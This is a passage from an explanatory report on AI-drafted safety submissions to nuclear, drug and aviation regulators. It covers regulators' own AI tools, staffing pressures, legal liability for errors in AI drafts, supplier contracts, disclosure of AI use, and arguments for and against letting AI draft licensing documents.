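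The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for approving pilot training told investigators that they had not known. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened, found in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Information about MCAS was scattered across documents that different people read.

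The 0.6 figure was correct when Boeing wrote it but was not updated after the design changed. An assessor could therefore have checked it against the original design and found no discrepancy. A language model that works from a superseded report can create the same problem by producing a draft that matches its source but not the current design. Regulators can guard against this by asking the applicant to list every design change made since each safety analysis and to say who assessed the change.

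The NRC has also had trouble with changing designs. The design of NuScale's small reactor changed considerably during the review. Dave and colleagues cite the redesign of valves in the emergency cooling system, which caused much repeated work. They add that the NRC's technical branches have traditionally reviewed chapters in isolation, which makes it harder to judge a plant as a whole. Software could help by comparing all the chapters, but it cannot detect a design change that the applicant has not filed.

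The comparison has limits, because better documents alone would not have fixed the failures of management and oversight at Boeing and the FAA. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from its customers, pilots and the FAA. The committee also criticised the FAA's practice of authorising Boeing employees to do certification work on the agency's behalf.

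### Regulators use AI as well

NRC staff have their own generative AI tool, SimplifAI. Its "companions" combine a chosen set of documents with prepared prompts for a particular job. The project manager companion helps with routine work such as summarising an application, preparing for the first meeting and checking whether the applicant has addressed the required elements, which is the core of an acceptance review.

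The tool can also sort the sections of an application into three bins under the graded approach. Nakanishi's example prompt has the tool name the criterion behind each choice and explain it, so a manager can check the result quickly. The manager should check it because a sorting mistake could do more harm than a bad summary. If the tool puts an important section in the wrong bin, the specialists may never give it the attention it needs.

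In Nakanishi's account, the companion for technical reviewers was at an earlier stage. Staff were testing prompts on current applications, for example to compare a request with precedents and check it against past requests for additional information. According to the slides, AI must remain an assistance tool, and the agency will not take shortcuts in choosing its source documents. NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, a January 2026 inventory, also lists Microsoft Copilot as in use, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini as at an earlier stage.

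In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, credited AI with shortening reviews, by months according to the article's headline (Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). That is plausible, since searching decades of licensing documents is slow and language models are good at it.

But the NRC made several other changes at about the same time. According to NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, staff now draft safety evaluations earlier, and the agency has cut its estimates of review time and resources by at least 15 per cent. NRC's *Efficiency in Motion* (2026), a conference poster, credits the graded approach, audits and meetings before filing. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports new reactors, had already described shorter reviews that it said were no less diligent.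 Nobody has published a comparison that separates the effect of AI from that of the other changes.

A shorter review is also no evidence that staff find as many errors as before. The NRC could test this by planting errors in an old application and having staff review it with and without SimplifAI. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for the NRC lists seven areas in which the agency will measure progress, including productivity, adoption and public confidence, but error detection is not among them.

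The FDA launched a similar assistant, Elsa, for all its staff in June 2025. The agency said employees were already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols, summarise reports of side effects and identify high-priority targets for inspection. The next month CNN reported that, according to some FDA employees, Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented research. The agency's leaders said its use was voluntary. The employees' accounts date from Elsa's first weeks, and models have improved a great deal since. But the accounts still show that a regulator's reviewers can face the same problem as applicants in checking AI output.

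### Fewer staff and shorter deadlines

According to the NRC's inventory, SimplifAI should help reduce the risks from staff attrition, which are considerable. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC lost about 500 staff on net from July 2024 to June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. Retirements are a particular problem for this kind of review because an experienced engineer may recognise a suspicious value that a newcomer would accept.

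In the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year, the NRC hired 72 people and lost 357. The losses slowed from April to June, when 68 people left and 55 joined, but about 50 summer interns started that quarter and may account for most of the arrivals. The agency expected staffing for the year to be about 12 per cent below budget.

In 2024, Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire directly and pay more. GAO found that the agency had used neither by July 2026, although it had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people. Officials said they first needed to finish a reorganisation and work out which skills the agency lacked. The planning tool for identifying those skills was late.

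Meanwhile, the deadlines are getting shorter. A 2025 executive order calls for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. The NRC has aligned its schedules with the order's 12- and 18-month periods but has left binding deadlines to a future rule. Since October 2026 it has capped the fees it charges for many reviews. If the fees for a difficult review reach the cap, the NRC presumably cannot bill the applicant for the extra hours, which gives managers a reason to keep questions to a minimum.

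The NRC is also overhauling its rules, and its chairman told Reuters that the work will continue well into 2027 (Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The overhaul includes 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a September letter to the chairman published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). In the letter, the chairman was asked whether the agency has adequately evaluated their combined effect on safety. Reviewers will have to learn new requirements while they work through more applications, and an AI tool that still has the old guidance in its library could mislead them.

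A review can be faster without being worse, because some of the time in a long review is spent waiting for letters, and an assistant that finds a precedent in minutes leaves more time for judgement. The risk is that managers use all the saved time to shorten the review and leave no extra time for checking. In the sampling example, if staff have time to check only 200 of the 500 most important statements instead of 300, their chance of checking any particular one falls from 60 to 40 per cent.

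### When applicant and regulator use similar models

Applicants and regulators already buy from some of the same suppliers. Microsoft makes both the drafting tool used in the Idaho trial and Copilot, which NRC staff use to research precedents and compare documents. Even models from different companies can miss the same kinds of errors, so a regulator's tool may miss some of the errors that an applicant's tool missed. Nobody has measured how often this happens with real submissions.

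The applicant's and the regulator's tools may also rely on the same documents. Atomic Canyon, which sells AI to the nuclear industry, based its model on more than 50 million pages of NRC documents, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). The NRC's companions draw on the same history of past requests, questions and evaluations.

A regulator's tool that compared the AI draft for Farley with past requests could miss the draft's errors. The draft's coolant temperature was wrong for Farley but close to the one in the Byron and Braidwood request. If the tool compared the two, it would find similar wording and a similar temperature, which would look reassuring. Only a comparison with Farley's own documents would expose the wrong temperature. The draft's false statement about earthquake loads would also look normal beside past requests.

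Past requests for additional information create a similar problem. Many are public, so an applicant can check its draft against them before filing. This should remove familiar faults and save everyone time. But when the NRC asks the same questions, it will learn little, and an unfamiliar kind of error could pass both checks.

A regulator can keep its review more independent by starting from different evidence. It can run its own simulations, which don't depend on the applicant's prose, and audit the original calculations. Both methods take up the time of experienced staff, whom the NRC is losing.

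*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating much of the exchange between applicant and regulator. Each side's AI agent would send the other structured questions and answers, while people would still make the decisions that matter most for safety. The case for this rests on an analysis of more than 1,200 NRC documents, which found that 95 per cent of interactions raised no blocking issue. The paper projects that the process would take 15 months instead of 42 and cost between $21 million and $44 million instead of $89 million. These figures come from a model of the process and a pilot, not from a real licensing decision, and the 42-month starting point is a reconstruction.

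The proposal would make errors easier to trace, because the shared record would keep every message and reveal any later tampering. But nobody can be sure a question is routine until someone has answered it properly. A request to confirm one temperature may reveal that an engineer never did the analysis behind it. The design also prevents the regulator's agent from reading the applicant's private files unless the applicant discloses them. If the applicant's agent answers from the same faulty draft, the two agents could agree on a wrong value and close the question without a person opening the source document.

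## Who is answerable when a submission is wrong?

The applicant answers for almost everything in a submission, even if a language model wrote it. US nuclear, medicines and aviation rules appear to make no exception for AI-drafted text. The people who sign can also face penalties, mainly if they knew something was false. AI suppliers usually limit their liability by contract, and people harmed by an error can rarely make the regulator pay for missing it.

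### The nuclear applicant's duty

The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (10 CFR 50.9) requires information from an applicant or licence holder to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule also covers records the company must keep, so a false entry in a required verification record can violate the rule even if the NRC never receives the record.

An error or omission is material if it could influence a reasonable NRC reviewer, whether or not it did. A wrong page reference would rarely meet that test, but a wrong safety limit normally would.

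The rule does not mention intent. A federal appeals court had already taken this approach in 1978, in a case about the North Anna plant in Virginia, whose owner had omitted evidence of a geological fault from what it told the regulator. The court held that a company can make a "material false statement" without knowing that it is false. An applicant therefore can't defend a wrong value by showing that a model produced it and nobody noticed.

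The NRC is more lenient in practice than the rule suggests. Under its enforcement policy, it normally takes no action if a company finds and corrects an error before the agency relies on the information or asks about it. This gives the company a good reason to keep checking a submission after filing it.

A company must also tell the NRC within two working days if it identifies information with a significant implication for public health and safety. The two days begin when the company recognises the significance, so the deadline may never apply to a company that doesn't look for errors, though that company would still be responsible for the inaccurate submission.

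An applicant is responsible for its submission even when someone else supplied the information. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from government reactor demonstrations. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement and must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This matters for tools such as Gordian, which turned safety documents written for the Department of Energy into a chapter of an NRC application. A tool can convert a demonstration reactor's documents accurately and still leave out a difference the NRC needs to know about.

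The wording of these duties could change, because the NRC's proposed licensing overhaul was not yet final in autumn 2026.

### Unreliable drug applications

The FDA can act against a false statement without proving that anyone lied. It can end a drug trial if the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits required material information. It can also refuse or withdraw approval of a new drug because of an untrue material statement.

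Under its 1991 Application Integrity Policy, the FDA can also suspend scientific review of a company's pending applications until the company shows that its data are reliable. The agency has used the policy mainly in cases of suspected fraud, such as its 2009 action over falsified data from an Indian plant owned by the generic drug maker Ranbaxy. But the policy's procedures also cover data made unreliable by a pattern of errors, including errors caused by negligence or inadequate procedures.

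AI drafting could produce such a pattern without any intent to deceive. In the Takeda trial, the tool left out the dose-formulation analysis every time the rules required it. If a company filed a dozen summaries with the same fault, the FDA could reasonably ask what else the company's procedures had missed, though a single copying error would be very unlikely to prompt that question.

### The new aviation rule

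Until November 2025, 14 CFR 21.2 covered false statements in applications to certify aircraft and parts. The FAA then replaced it and similar rules with a common set, explained in *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025). In the eCFR's *General Requirements*, section 3.403 bans fraudulent or intentionally false statements and knowing omissions of material facts. Section 3.405 covers incorrect statements and omissions even if they are unintentional.

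The FAA first proposed to ban material errors and to let itself act against any approval held by the person who made one. Industry groups objected that this would punish honest mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems. The FAA conceded both points, so under the final rule an honest error is not an offence, and the agency can act only against the approval to which the error was material.

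If someone knowingly makes a false statement in a document, the FAA can impose a civil penalty or take away any approval that person holds, even one unrelated to the document. *Falsification rulemaking*, an explanation from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, gives the example of someone who falsifies a medical application and loses the certificate for their flying school.

An honest error can still have serious consequences. If the FAA certifies an aircraft design and later finds that an unintentional error was material to its decision, it can act against the certificate. The holder may reapply with corrected information, but an aircraft maker that loses its certificate in the meantime could have to stop deliveries.

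### Honest error, carelessness and knowing falsehood

The FAA treats a statement as intentionally false if it misrepresents a material fact and the person who made it knew it was false. Fraud also requires an intent to deceive and someone who acts on the statement. A language model cannot have knowledge or intent in this legal sense, so investigators have to ask what people at the company knew.

AI drafting makes it harder to decide who is answerable. If a model writes that a review took place when it did not, and nobody reads the sentence closely, nobody at the company may know that it is false. A rule that punished only knowingly false statements would then give people a reason to read drafts less closely.

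The NRC's enforcement policy partly closes this gap with a category called careless disregard, which falls between honest error and deliberate falsehood. Careless disregard is reckless indifference to whether a requirement exists, what it means or whether it applies. The NRC treats such a violation as wilful, which usually makes it more serious.

| What happened to a wrong limit in an AI draft | Likely category | Likely consequence |
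|---|---|---|
| The verifier opened the source but misread the value | Honest error | Violation by the company if the value is material, often with no action if it corrects the error in time |
| A manager skipped verification and didn't care whether the rules required it | Careless disregard | More serious violation by the company |
| An engineer saw that the source gave another value and filed the draft anyway | Deliberate misconduct | Action against the engineer as well as the company, and possible prosecution |

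The last row falls under 10 CFR 50.5. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Deliberate misconduct*, covers applicants, licence holders and their employees, as well as contractors, suppliers, consultants and subcontractors. They may not knowingly submit information that is inaccurate or incomplete in a way that matters to the NRC. The rule also covers misconduct that would have caused a violation if it had gone undetected, so a dishonest author is still answerable when a reviewer catches the misconduct.

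The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how hard it can be to prove that someone knew a submission was false. In 2001 its operator overstated to the NRC how thoroughly it had inspected the reactor vessel's lid. The next year workers found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. In 2005 the NRC fined the company $5.45 million.

The government also prosecuted individuals. A jury convicted an engineering manager in 2007, after the judge instructed jurors that deliberate ignorance could count as knowledge. The NRC had also banned him from nuclear work for five years, but its licensing board overturned the ban in 2009. The deliberate-misconduct rule requires actual knowledge, and the board found that NRC staff had not proved he knew the statements were false.

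A manager who approves an AI draft without reading it, because they trust the tool, has probably not committed deliberate misconduct. But if the manager strongly suspects an error and avoids looking for it, US courts can treat that as knowledge in a criminal case. Under a general federal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a material false statement to an agency can go to prison for up to five years.

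### People who sign or seal documents

An officer of the company signs a reactor application under oath or affirmation, usually attesting that the contents are true to the best of the officer's knowledge and belief. The officer may rely on other people's work, so a wrong number that everyone missed does not make the signature perjury.

Those who sign for the checks may be more exposed. A verifier who only skims a section but signs that they compared it with its sources knows that the statement is false. Signing it could amount to deliberate misconduct even if every number in the section is correct. This may be the most realistic way for AI drafting to turn an ordinary mistake into a knowing falsehood, because verifiers may be tempted to skip the comparison and sign anyway when the tool is usually right.

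A US sponsor or its representative signs the form that accompanies an application to test a drug in people. The form warns that a wilfully false statement is a crime. The EU's medicines directive is more specific about authorship. It requires suitably qualified experts to draw up and sign the detailed summaries in an application to sell a medicine. The directive predates language models, but it is probably best read as allowing experts to use them if they know the evidence well enough to defend every conclusion. An expert who had read only the draft would not meet that standard. Someone could still argue that an expert who edits an AI draft hasn't "drawn up" the summary.

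Unlike an ordinary signature, a professional engineer's seal in the United States may generally go only on work that the engineer did personally or that others did under the engineer's responsible charge, meaning direct control and supervision. A safety analysis report usually doesn't need a seal, but some of its supporting documents do. The US code for nuclear components, for example, requires qualified engineers to certify design specifications.

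In a 2024 case, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers concluded that an engineer who sealed AI-assisted design documents after only a cursory review had not kept responsible charge. The board's opinions are advisory, but the state boards that license engineers apply the same principle and can suspend or revoke a licence. An engineer who seals an AI draft therefore has to be able to explain and defend the technical decisions in it.

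### What AI suppliers promise

Whether an AI supplier must share the cost of an AI error with the applicant usually depends first on their contract. Under standard business terms for language models, the customer typically accepts that output may be wrong and agrees to evaluate it before use. The terms also tend to exclude liability for lost profits and cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees.

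Courts generally enforce such terms between companies, though a cap may not protect a supplier that lied about its product. Sales language helps the buyer only if it becomes part of the agreement. For example, the trade press described Gordian's output as "computed and verified". An applicant that wants to rely on that promise should have it written into the contract, with "verified" defined.

If the error comes from a model that the toolmaker bought from another firm, the applicant normally has no contract with that firm. The toolmaker might recover some money from the firm, but only up to the liability cap in the contract between them.

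A large electricity or drug company can negotiate better terms, such as a higher cap on the supplier's liability, advance notice of model changes or a duty to report known faults. The duty to report may be worth more than the higher cap, since no realistic payment would cover a long reactor shutdown and early notice could prevent one. Suppliers have an understandable reason to resist unlimited liability, because they don't control which documents the applicant loads or how carefully its staff check the draft.

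US nuclear suppliers also have a duty that a contract can't remove. The deliberate-misconduct rule covers suppliers that knowingly provide goods or services related to an applicant's regulated activities. The NRC could act against a supplier that gave an applicant false test results for its drafting tool, knowing that the results mattered to the NRC.

### Could nuclear defect reporting cover a drafting tool?

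Another set of NRC rules, 10 CFR Part 21, requires companies to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. It applies to suppliers of "basic components", mostly equipment, such as valves and pumps, that a plant needs to shut down safely. The definition also includes safety-related design, analysis, testing and consulting services associated with that equipment.

Whether the rules cover a drafting tool depends on what it does. A tool that only turns finished engineering reports into prose is probably outside them, because the engineers have already done the safety-related analysis. The case for covering a tool is much stronger if it calculates a limit that designers then use. An AI agent that replaces a required design check falls between the two. The NRC doesn't appear to have decided a public case on any of these uses.

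Developers of general-purpose models can also avoid the duty to report defects. Under Part 21, an ordinary commercial product does not become a basic component until someone "dedicates" it by establishing, through tests and other checks, that it is suitable for a safety-related use. Whoever dedicates the product must evaluate and report its defects. The nuclear industry already dedicates engineering software this way. If a toolmaker dedicated a model from OpenAI, the toolmaker, not OpenAI, would have the reporting duty.

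A company with the duty normally has 60 days to evaluate a possible defect. Once a director or responsible officer learns of a reportable defect, the company has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. An officer who knowingly and consciously fails to report can face a civil penalty.

Part 21 defect reporting would suit faults in AI tools well. If one applicant found that a model version confused limits with operating ranges, the NRC could warn every other applicant that used it. An applicant that wants this protection now should write it into its contract with the vendor rather than wait for a ruling on whether Part 21 applies.

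### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. An injured person does not have to prove negligence, but still has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A court can presume a defect or causal link if it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

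Suppliers can't use contract terms to avoid this liability. An applicant's careless review also doesn't reduce what the supplier of a defective product owes an injured person, though the supplier may then try to recover part of the money from the applicant.

But the directive leaves out most of what a faulty submission would cost the applicant:

- Only natural persons can claim for their own losses, so an electricity or drug company can't.
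- Purely financial losses, such as lost sales from a delayed approval, do not give rise to a claim.
- It excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, and to the defective product itself.
- It excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes.
- It does not apply to damage from nuclear accidents where an international convention that EU countries have ratified already covers liability.

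Claims for death and personal injury remain possible, so a trial volunteer who received too high a first dose might have a claim against the drafting tool's supplier. It would be difficult, and much harder than a claim against the drug company. The volunteer would have to trace the dose back to the tool's error through the decisions of the applicant's reviewers, the regulator and the trial's doctors. The supplier would argue that a tool sold for first drafts, with clear warnings to check them, is not defective merely because one draft contains an error. It might also argue that the draft is information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product. That argument seems weaker when the claim is about the software that generated the text, but courts have not settled it.

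The nuclear exclusion matters because international conventions generally place liability for an accident on the plant's operator, whoever caused it. The United States reaches a similar result through the Price-Anderson Act, under which the operator's insurance and an industry-wide fund pay public claims, including those for which a supplier is legally liable. These systems make it easier for victims to get paid, but they give an AI supplier little financial reason to worry about a nuclear accident.

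### What approval changes

Approval lets the applicant run a reactor, sell a drug or produce an aircraft, but it does not certify that every sentence in the submission is true. The applicant's duties continue after approval. The NRC can revoke a licence for a material false statement in the application, even after years of operation.

Approval also gives a company only limited protection against claims by people it harms. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a patient who had lost an arm after an injection keep her award for inadequate warnings, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. Ten years later, in *Merck v. Albrecht*, the court said a drug maker can use the FDA's position as a defence against such a claim only if it shows that it fully informed the agency of the reasons for the warning and that the agency said it would not approve the warning. An omission from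 an AI-drafted summary could ruin that defence, because the company would not have fully informed the agency.

Patients usually can't sue over the false submission itself. In *Buckman* (2001), a medical device case, the Supreme Court barred state-law claims that a company had defrauded the FDA. It left such fraud to the FDA, which has its own powers to investigate and punish it.

### Can people sue the regulator?

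People can sometimes sue the US government for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. The leading case on safety reviews, *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), arose from a fire on a Boeing 707 in 1973. The aircraft's certification had relied on spot checks, and there was no sign that the government had inspected the waste bin where the fire apparently started. The Supreme Court held that the government could not be sued over the choice to use spot checks, because the agency had to decide how to use limited staff. The manufacturer was responsible for ensuring that the aircraft met the rules.

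The owner of the Three Mile Island plant lost on the same ground in a federal appeals court in 1984. It had sought about $4 billion from the government after the 1979 accident, arguing that the NRC had failed to warn it about an earlier incident at a similar plant.

The protection does not apply when a rule leaves the regulator no choice. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that officials had allegedly licensed without first receiving required test data. By the same reasoning, the government would probably be protected if NRC managers used SimplifAI to decide which sections deserve most attention and the selection was poor. It would be more exposed to liability if staff used the tool in place of a check that a rule required them to make.

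British courts have also been reluctant to let applicants blame regulators. In *Philcox v Civil Aviation Authority* (1995), the Court of Appeal rejected an aircraft owner's claim that the authority should have found defects in his plane. The inspections existed to protect the public, and the owner was responsible for maintaining the aircraft. An applicant whose AI draft contains a wrong limit would face the same objection. A regulator that misses the error may still have to answer to a legislature, an auditor or a public inquiry.

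### What the FDA says about drafting with AI

Among US regulators, the FDA has come closest to a written position on AI drafting, in a draft guidance that mostly leaves such drafting out of its scope. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Applicants would define the question the model helps to answer, assess the risk of relying on the model, and plan and document tests of whether it is good enough for that use.

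The draft guidance does not cover AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as drafting a submission, as long as the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official whom the guidance names as a contact, was more definite than the text when she described regulatory authoring simply as out of scope at a conference that Eglovitch (2025) covered in *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*.

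Correcting grammar is clearly excluded, and using a model to work out a no observed adverse effect level from animal data is clearly covered because the model produces safety information. A summary of 61 study reports is harder to classify. The model adds no data, but it selects and orders the findings, and a wrong level in the summary could change the first human dose.

If the exclusion depends on whether a draft actually affects safety, an applicant can't apply it in advance, because the answer may depend on an error that nobody has found yet. A more practical test is what could happen if the draft were wrong and the reviewers missed it. By that test, a toxicology summary needs much stronger evidence of checking than a cover letter. This is similar to how model risk is already assessed under the guidance, which is by how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision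 would be. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask it early.

Fakhouri saw another grey area in trial operations and manufacturing, where AI use may never appear in a submission but an inspector can still examine it. Purolea's AI-written manufacturing records are an example. The FDA could object to them without AI guidance because its ordinary rules already required the quality unit to review such records. The exclusion in the draft guidance likewise gives no protection from the rules on untrue statements.

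The guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as a draft, and the agency's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among its 2026 entries up to 20 October. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA also planned a supplement on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. The supplement could help with Fakhouri's grey area, but the agency does not have to follow its published agenda.

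Leadership changes at the FDA make the timing harder to predict. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left by July. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority.

### Other regulators

The NRC appears to have no rule or guide specifically for applicants that draft with AI. In early 2025 an official said the agency was considering whether it needed one central guide on AI for users including licence applicants, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page last updated in November 2025, lists a study of gaps in the agency's rules and promises further work on a framework. The agency discussed AI in the nuclear sector again at a public workshop in September 2026. (Anyone searching for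 newer US documents should also try "super intelligence" or "SI", which the FDA (2026) explains that federal agencies now use in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.)

The NRC's policy on its own use of AI does not govern AI use outside the agency, according to a copy kept by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025). An applicant therefore can't treat the NRC's approval of a model for its own staff as approval to use that model for a safety analysis report.

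In 2024 the NRC and the nuclear regulators of Britain and Canada published a paper on AI. *Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector* (Himmelstein, 2024) describes the paper's high-level principles for using AI safely and securely. The principles are useful to a company that wants AI to help run a plant, but they do not set a procedure for checking an AI-written chapter.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a licence holder to be an "intelligent customer", able to specify what it needs from contractors, supervise them and judge the technical quality of their work. The regulator developed this idea for human contractors, but it applies easily to AI. A company that could not have written or judged a safety case itself should not file one that a model wrote. Canada's nuclear safety act makes it an offence to knowingly make a false or misleading statement to the regulator, with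 no exception for AI.

The European Medicines Agency's reflection paper of September 2024 covers AI that drafts, edits or translates product information, such as the leaflet in a medicine box. The agency expects close human supervision because language models can produce plausible text that is wrong or incomplete. It also expects companies to have a quality review that makes sure the text is correct before they submit it. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to toxicology summaries, which the passage does not mention.

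In January 2026, the EMA and the FDA issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) highlights their emphasis on matching the level of care to the risk. The FDA's notice (2026) describes them as principles for AI that generates evidence, so they do not settle how to review a draft based on existing evidence.

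Aviation authorities have concentrated on AI in aircraft and air traffic systems. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety and the programme of its European counterpart, EASA, mainly cover how to show that such systems are safe. Neither authority appears to have published a rule on AI-drafted certification documents.

### Must an applicant disclose that it used AI?

None of these regulators appears to have a general rule requiring applicants to disclose that a language model drafted a submission. Fakhouri said that the FDA's drug centre had received more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, but her examples were uses such as selecting trial patients and predicting outcomes. A company could have used a model to write a summary without being counted in that total.

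The EU's AI Act requires disclosure for some AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. But it exempts text that a person has reviewed if someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A confidential drug application is not published to inform the public, and a company that reviewed its submission properly could probably use the exemption for any part that became public.

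The duty to be accurate can still require a company to disclose that it used AI. If the NRC asks how the company prepared a section, a false answer could be a material false statement. A submission that says qualified engineers wrote and checked an analysis is misleading if a model wrote it and nobody checked it. The company can more easily defend not mentioning the tool if people have verified all of the content.

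Disclosure of AI use would let reviewers look for errors typical of AI drafts, such as reports of work that nobody did. If a model version proved faulty, the regulator could find other submissions drafted with it. Disclosure would also make it possible to count errors in AI-drafted and human-written submissions separately, which nobody can do now.

A yes-or-no label for AI use would soon become useless, because nearly every submission will have involved AI at some point, if only to correct grammar. It might also lead reviewers to distrust a carefully checked draft or encourage applicants to hide their use of AI. Regulators would learn more from a short statement for each important section. It could give the model and version, whether the model wrote prose or calculated values, and who compared the section with its sources.

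### One wrong limit and everyone who might answer for it

Suppose a company wants to build a gas-cooled reactor in the United States. Its accident analysis supports a maximum coolant temperature of 850°C at the reactor outlet. The drafting tool takes the figure from a document about another design and writes 950°C. The author and the verifier both miss the error, the licensing director signs the application, and the NRC approves it. The plant's binding operating rules now allow 950°C.

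Two years later the operator raises the temperature to 870°C. An engineer planning a test notices that the accident analysis covers temperatures only up to 850°C. Nobody is hurt, but the company shuts the reactor down for 40 days while it inspects components and corrects its documents.

The operator has followed its licence but has given the NRC inaccurate information about a material limit. It must notify the agency within two working days of recognising that the error has significant implications for safety. The NRC can cite the operator for the original error. A prompt report would count in the operator's favour, though the agency had already relied on the wrong figure. If the shutdown costs $1 million a day, the operator also loses $40 million.

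The consequences for staff depend on what they knew. A verifier who opened the accident analysis and misread the number made an honest error. A verifier who never opened it but signed a record saying they had could face action for deliberate misconduct. The licensing director would probably face no action if the file showed completed checks. But if the director had received an email pointing out the 850 figure and filed the application anyway, both the NRC and a prosecutor could investigate.

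The operator then turns to the toolmaker, which charges $300,000 a year and caps its liability at that amount. Even if the operator can prove that the toolmaker broke the contract, the operator recovers at most 0.75 per cent of its loss. Part 21 probably doesn't require the toolmaker to report the fault, because the tool only described a limit that engineers had already calculated. Even if the operator tells the toolmaker, other customers may not hear about the fault unless the toolmaker chooses to warn them or has agreed to.

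The NRC corrects the licence and may ask why its reviewers did not compare the limit with the accident analysis. The agency will almost certainly not have to pay the operator, because its staff have to choose which values to check and the operator was responsible for the number.

If the reactor were in the EU, the new directive would not help the operator either, because the operator is a company and its loss is financial. A worker burned by an overheated component could try to claim from the tool's maker, unless a nuclear liability convention already covered the accident. The worker would need evidence that the tool had introduced the figure of 950, and that evidence might exist only if the operator had kept the original draft.

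## Should AI draft safety documents at all?

Some safety specialists reject the assumption behind the checks and duties described so far, that AI may write the first draft if people review it properly. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) makes the fullest public case against AI drafting in nuclear licensing. Guerra and Khlaaf wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large AI companies. The institute later called on the federal government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting.

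Guerra and Khlaaf argue that models make errors, that even tiny errors in licensing can lead to disaster, and that an operator comes to understand its plant partly by preparing the safety case. These claims need different kinds of evidence. A better model would weaken the argument about errors but not the one about understanding.

### How current is the evidence on errors?

Guerra and Khlaaf's main figure comes from a 2024 OpenAI test of short factual questions, on which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored below 50 per cent. The models answered from memory, whereas a drafting tool gives its model the source documents, so the score is weak evidence of how often such a tool would get a containment pressure wrong. Guerra and Khlaaf contrast these scores with the 95 to 99 per cent reliability expected of nuclear systems, but that reliability is the chance that equipment works when needed,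 not the share of questions answered correctly.

They also cite 2025 research showing that models overgeneralise when they summarise scientific papers. Summarising is closer to drafting because the model is given the source. A toxicology summary with the same fault might report that a drug caused no liver damage when the study found none in rats at one dose.

Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence that newer models hallucinate more comes from 2025 press reports. In the later Idaho trial, two newer chatbots gave the correct leakage limit, which the GPT-4o tool had got wrong. Guerra and Khlaaf also cite a news story that OpenAI has conceded hallucinations cannot be eliminated. The OpenAI paper behind that story makes the narrower claim that a model can avoid them by declining to answer when it is unsure. The AI Now Institute's call for a ban relies on the same sources and adds no newer ones.

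The cited figures are therefore a poor guide to current tools, although the drafting trials show that AI drafts contain errors. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an article on how agencies write regulations, warns that accepted views of model quality quickly go out of date. This is a reason not to base a ban on GPT-4o's score or to drop a check because this year's model did well.

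A review by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), has held up better. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* found 14 works on using language models for safety arguments, eight of which tested whether the method worked. Some tests asked a model about notation explained in online manuals. Others compared its output with small published examples that it could have seen in training. In one test, a model fully matched more than half of the known objections to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that this ability extends to a full safety argument in any industry. The later nuclear trials don't provide that evidence, because they mainly tested whether a tool can describe a plant from existing documents.

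Guerra and Khlaaf also expect that carefully checking an AI draft would take longer than writing by hand. They base this on a study by the research group METR, in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools from early 2025. Programming is different work and the tools are old. But the programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, so there is good reason to be cautious about the Idaho analysts' guess that their tool would halve the total effort.

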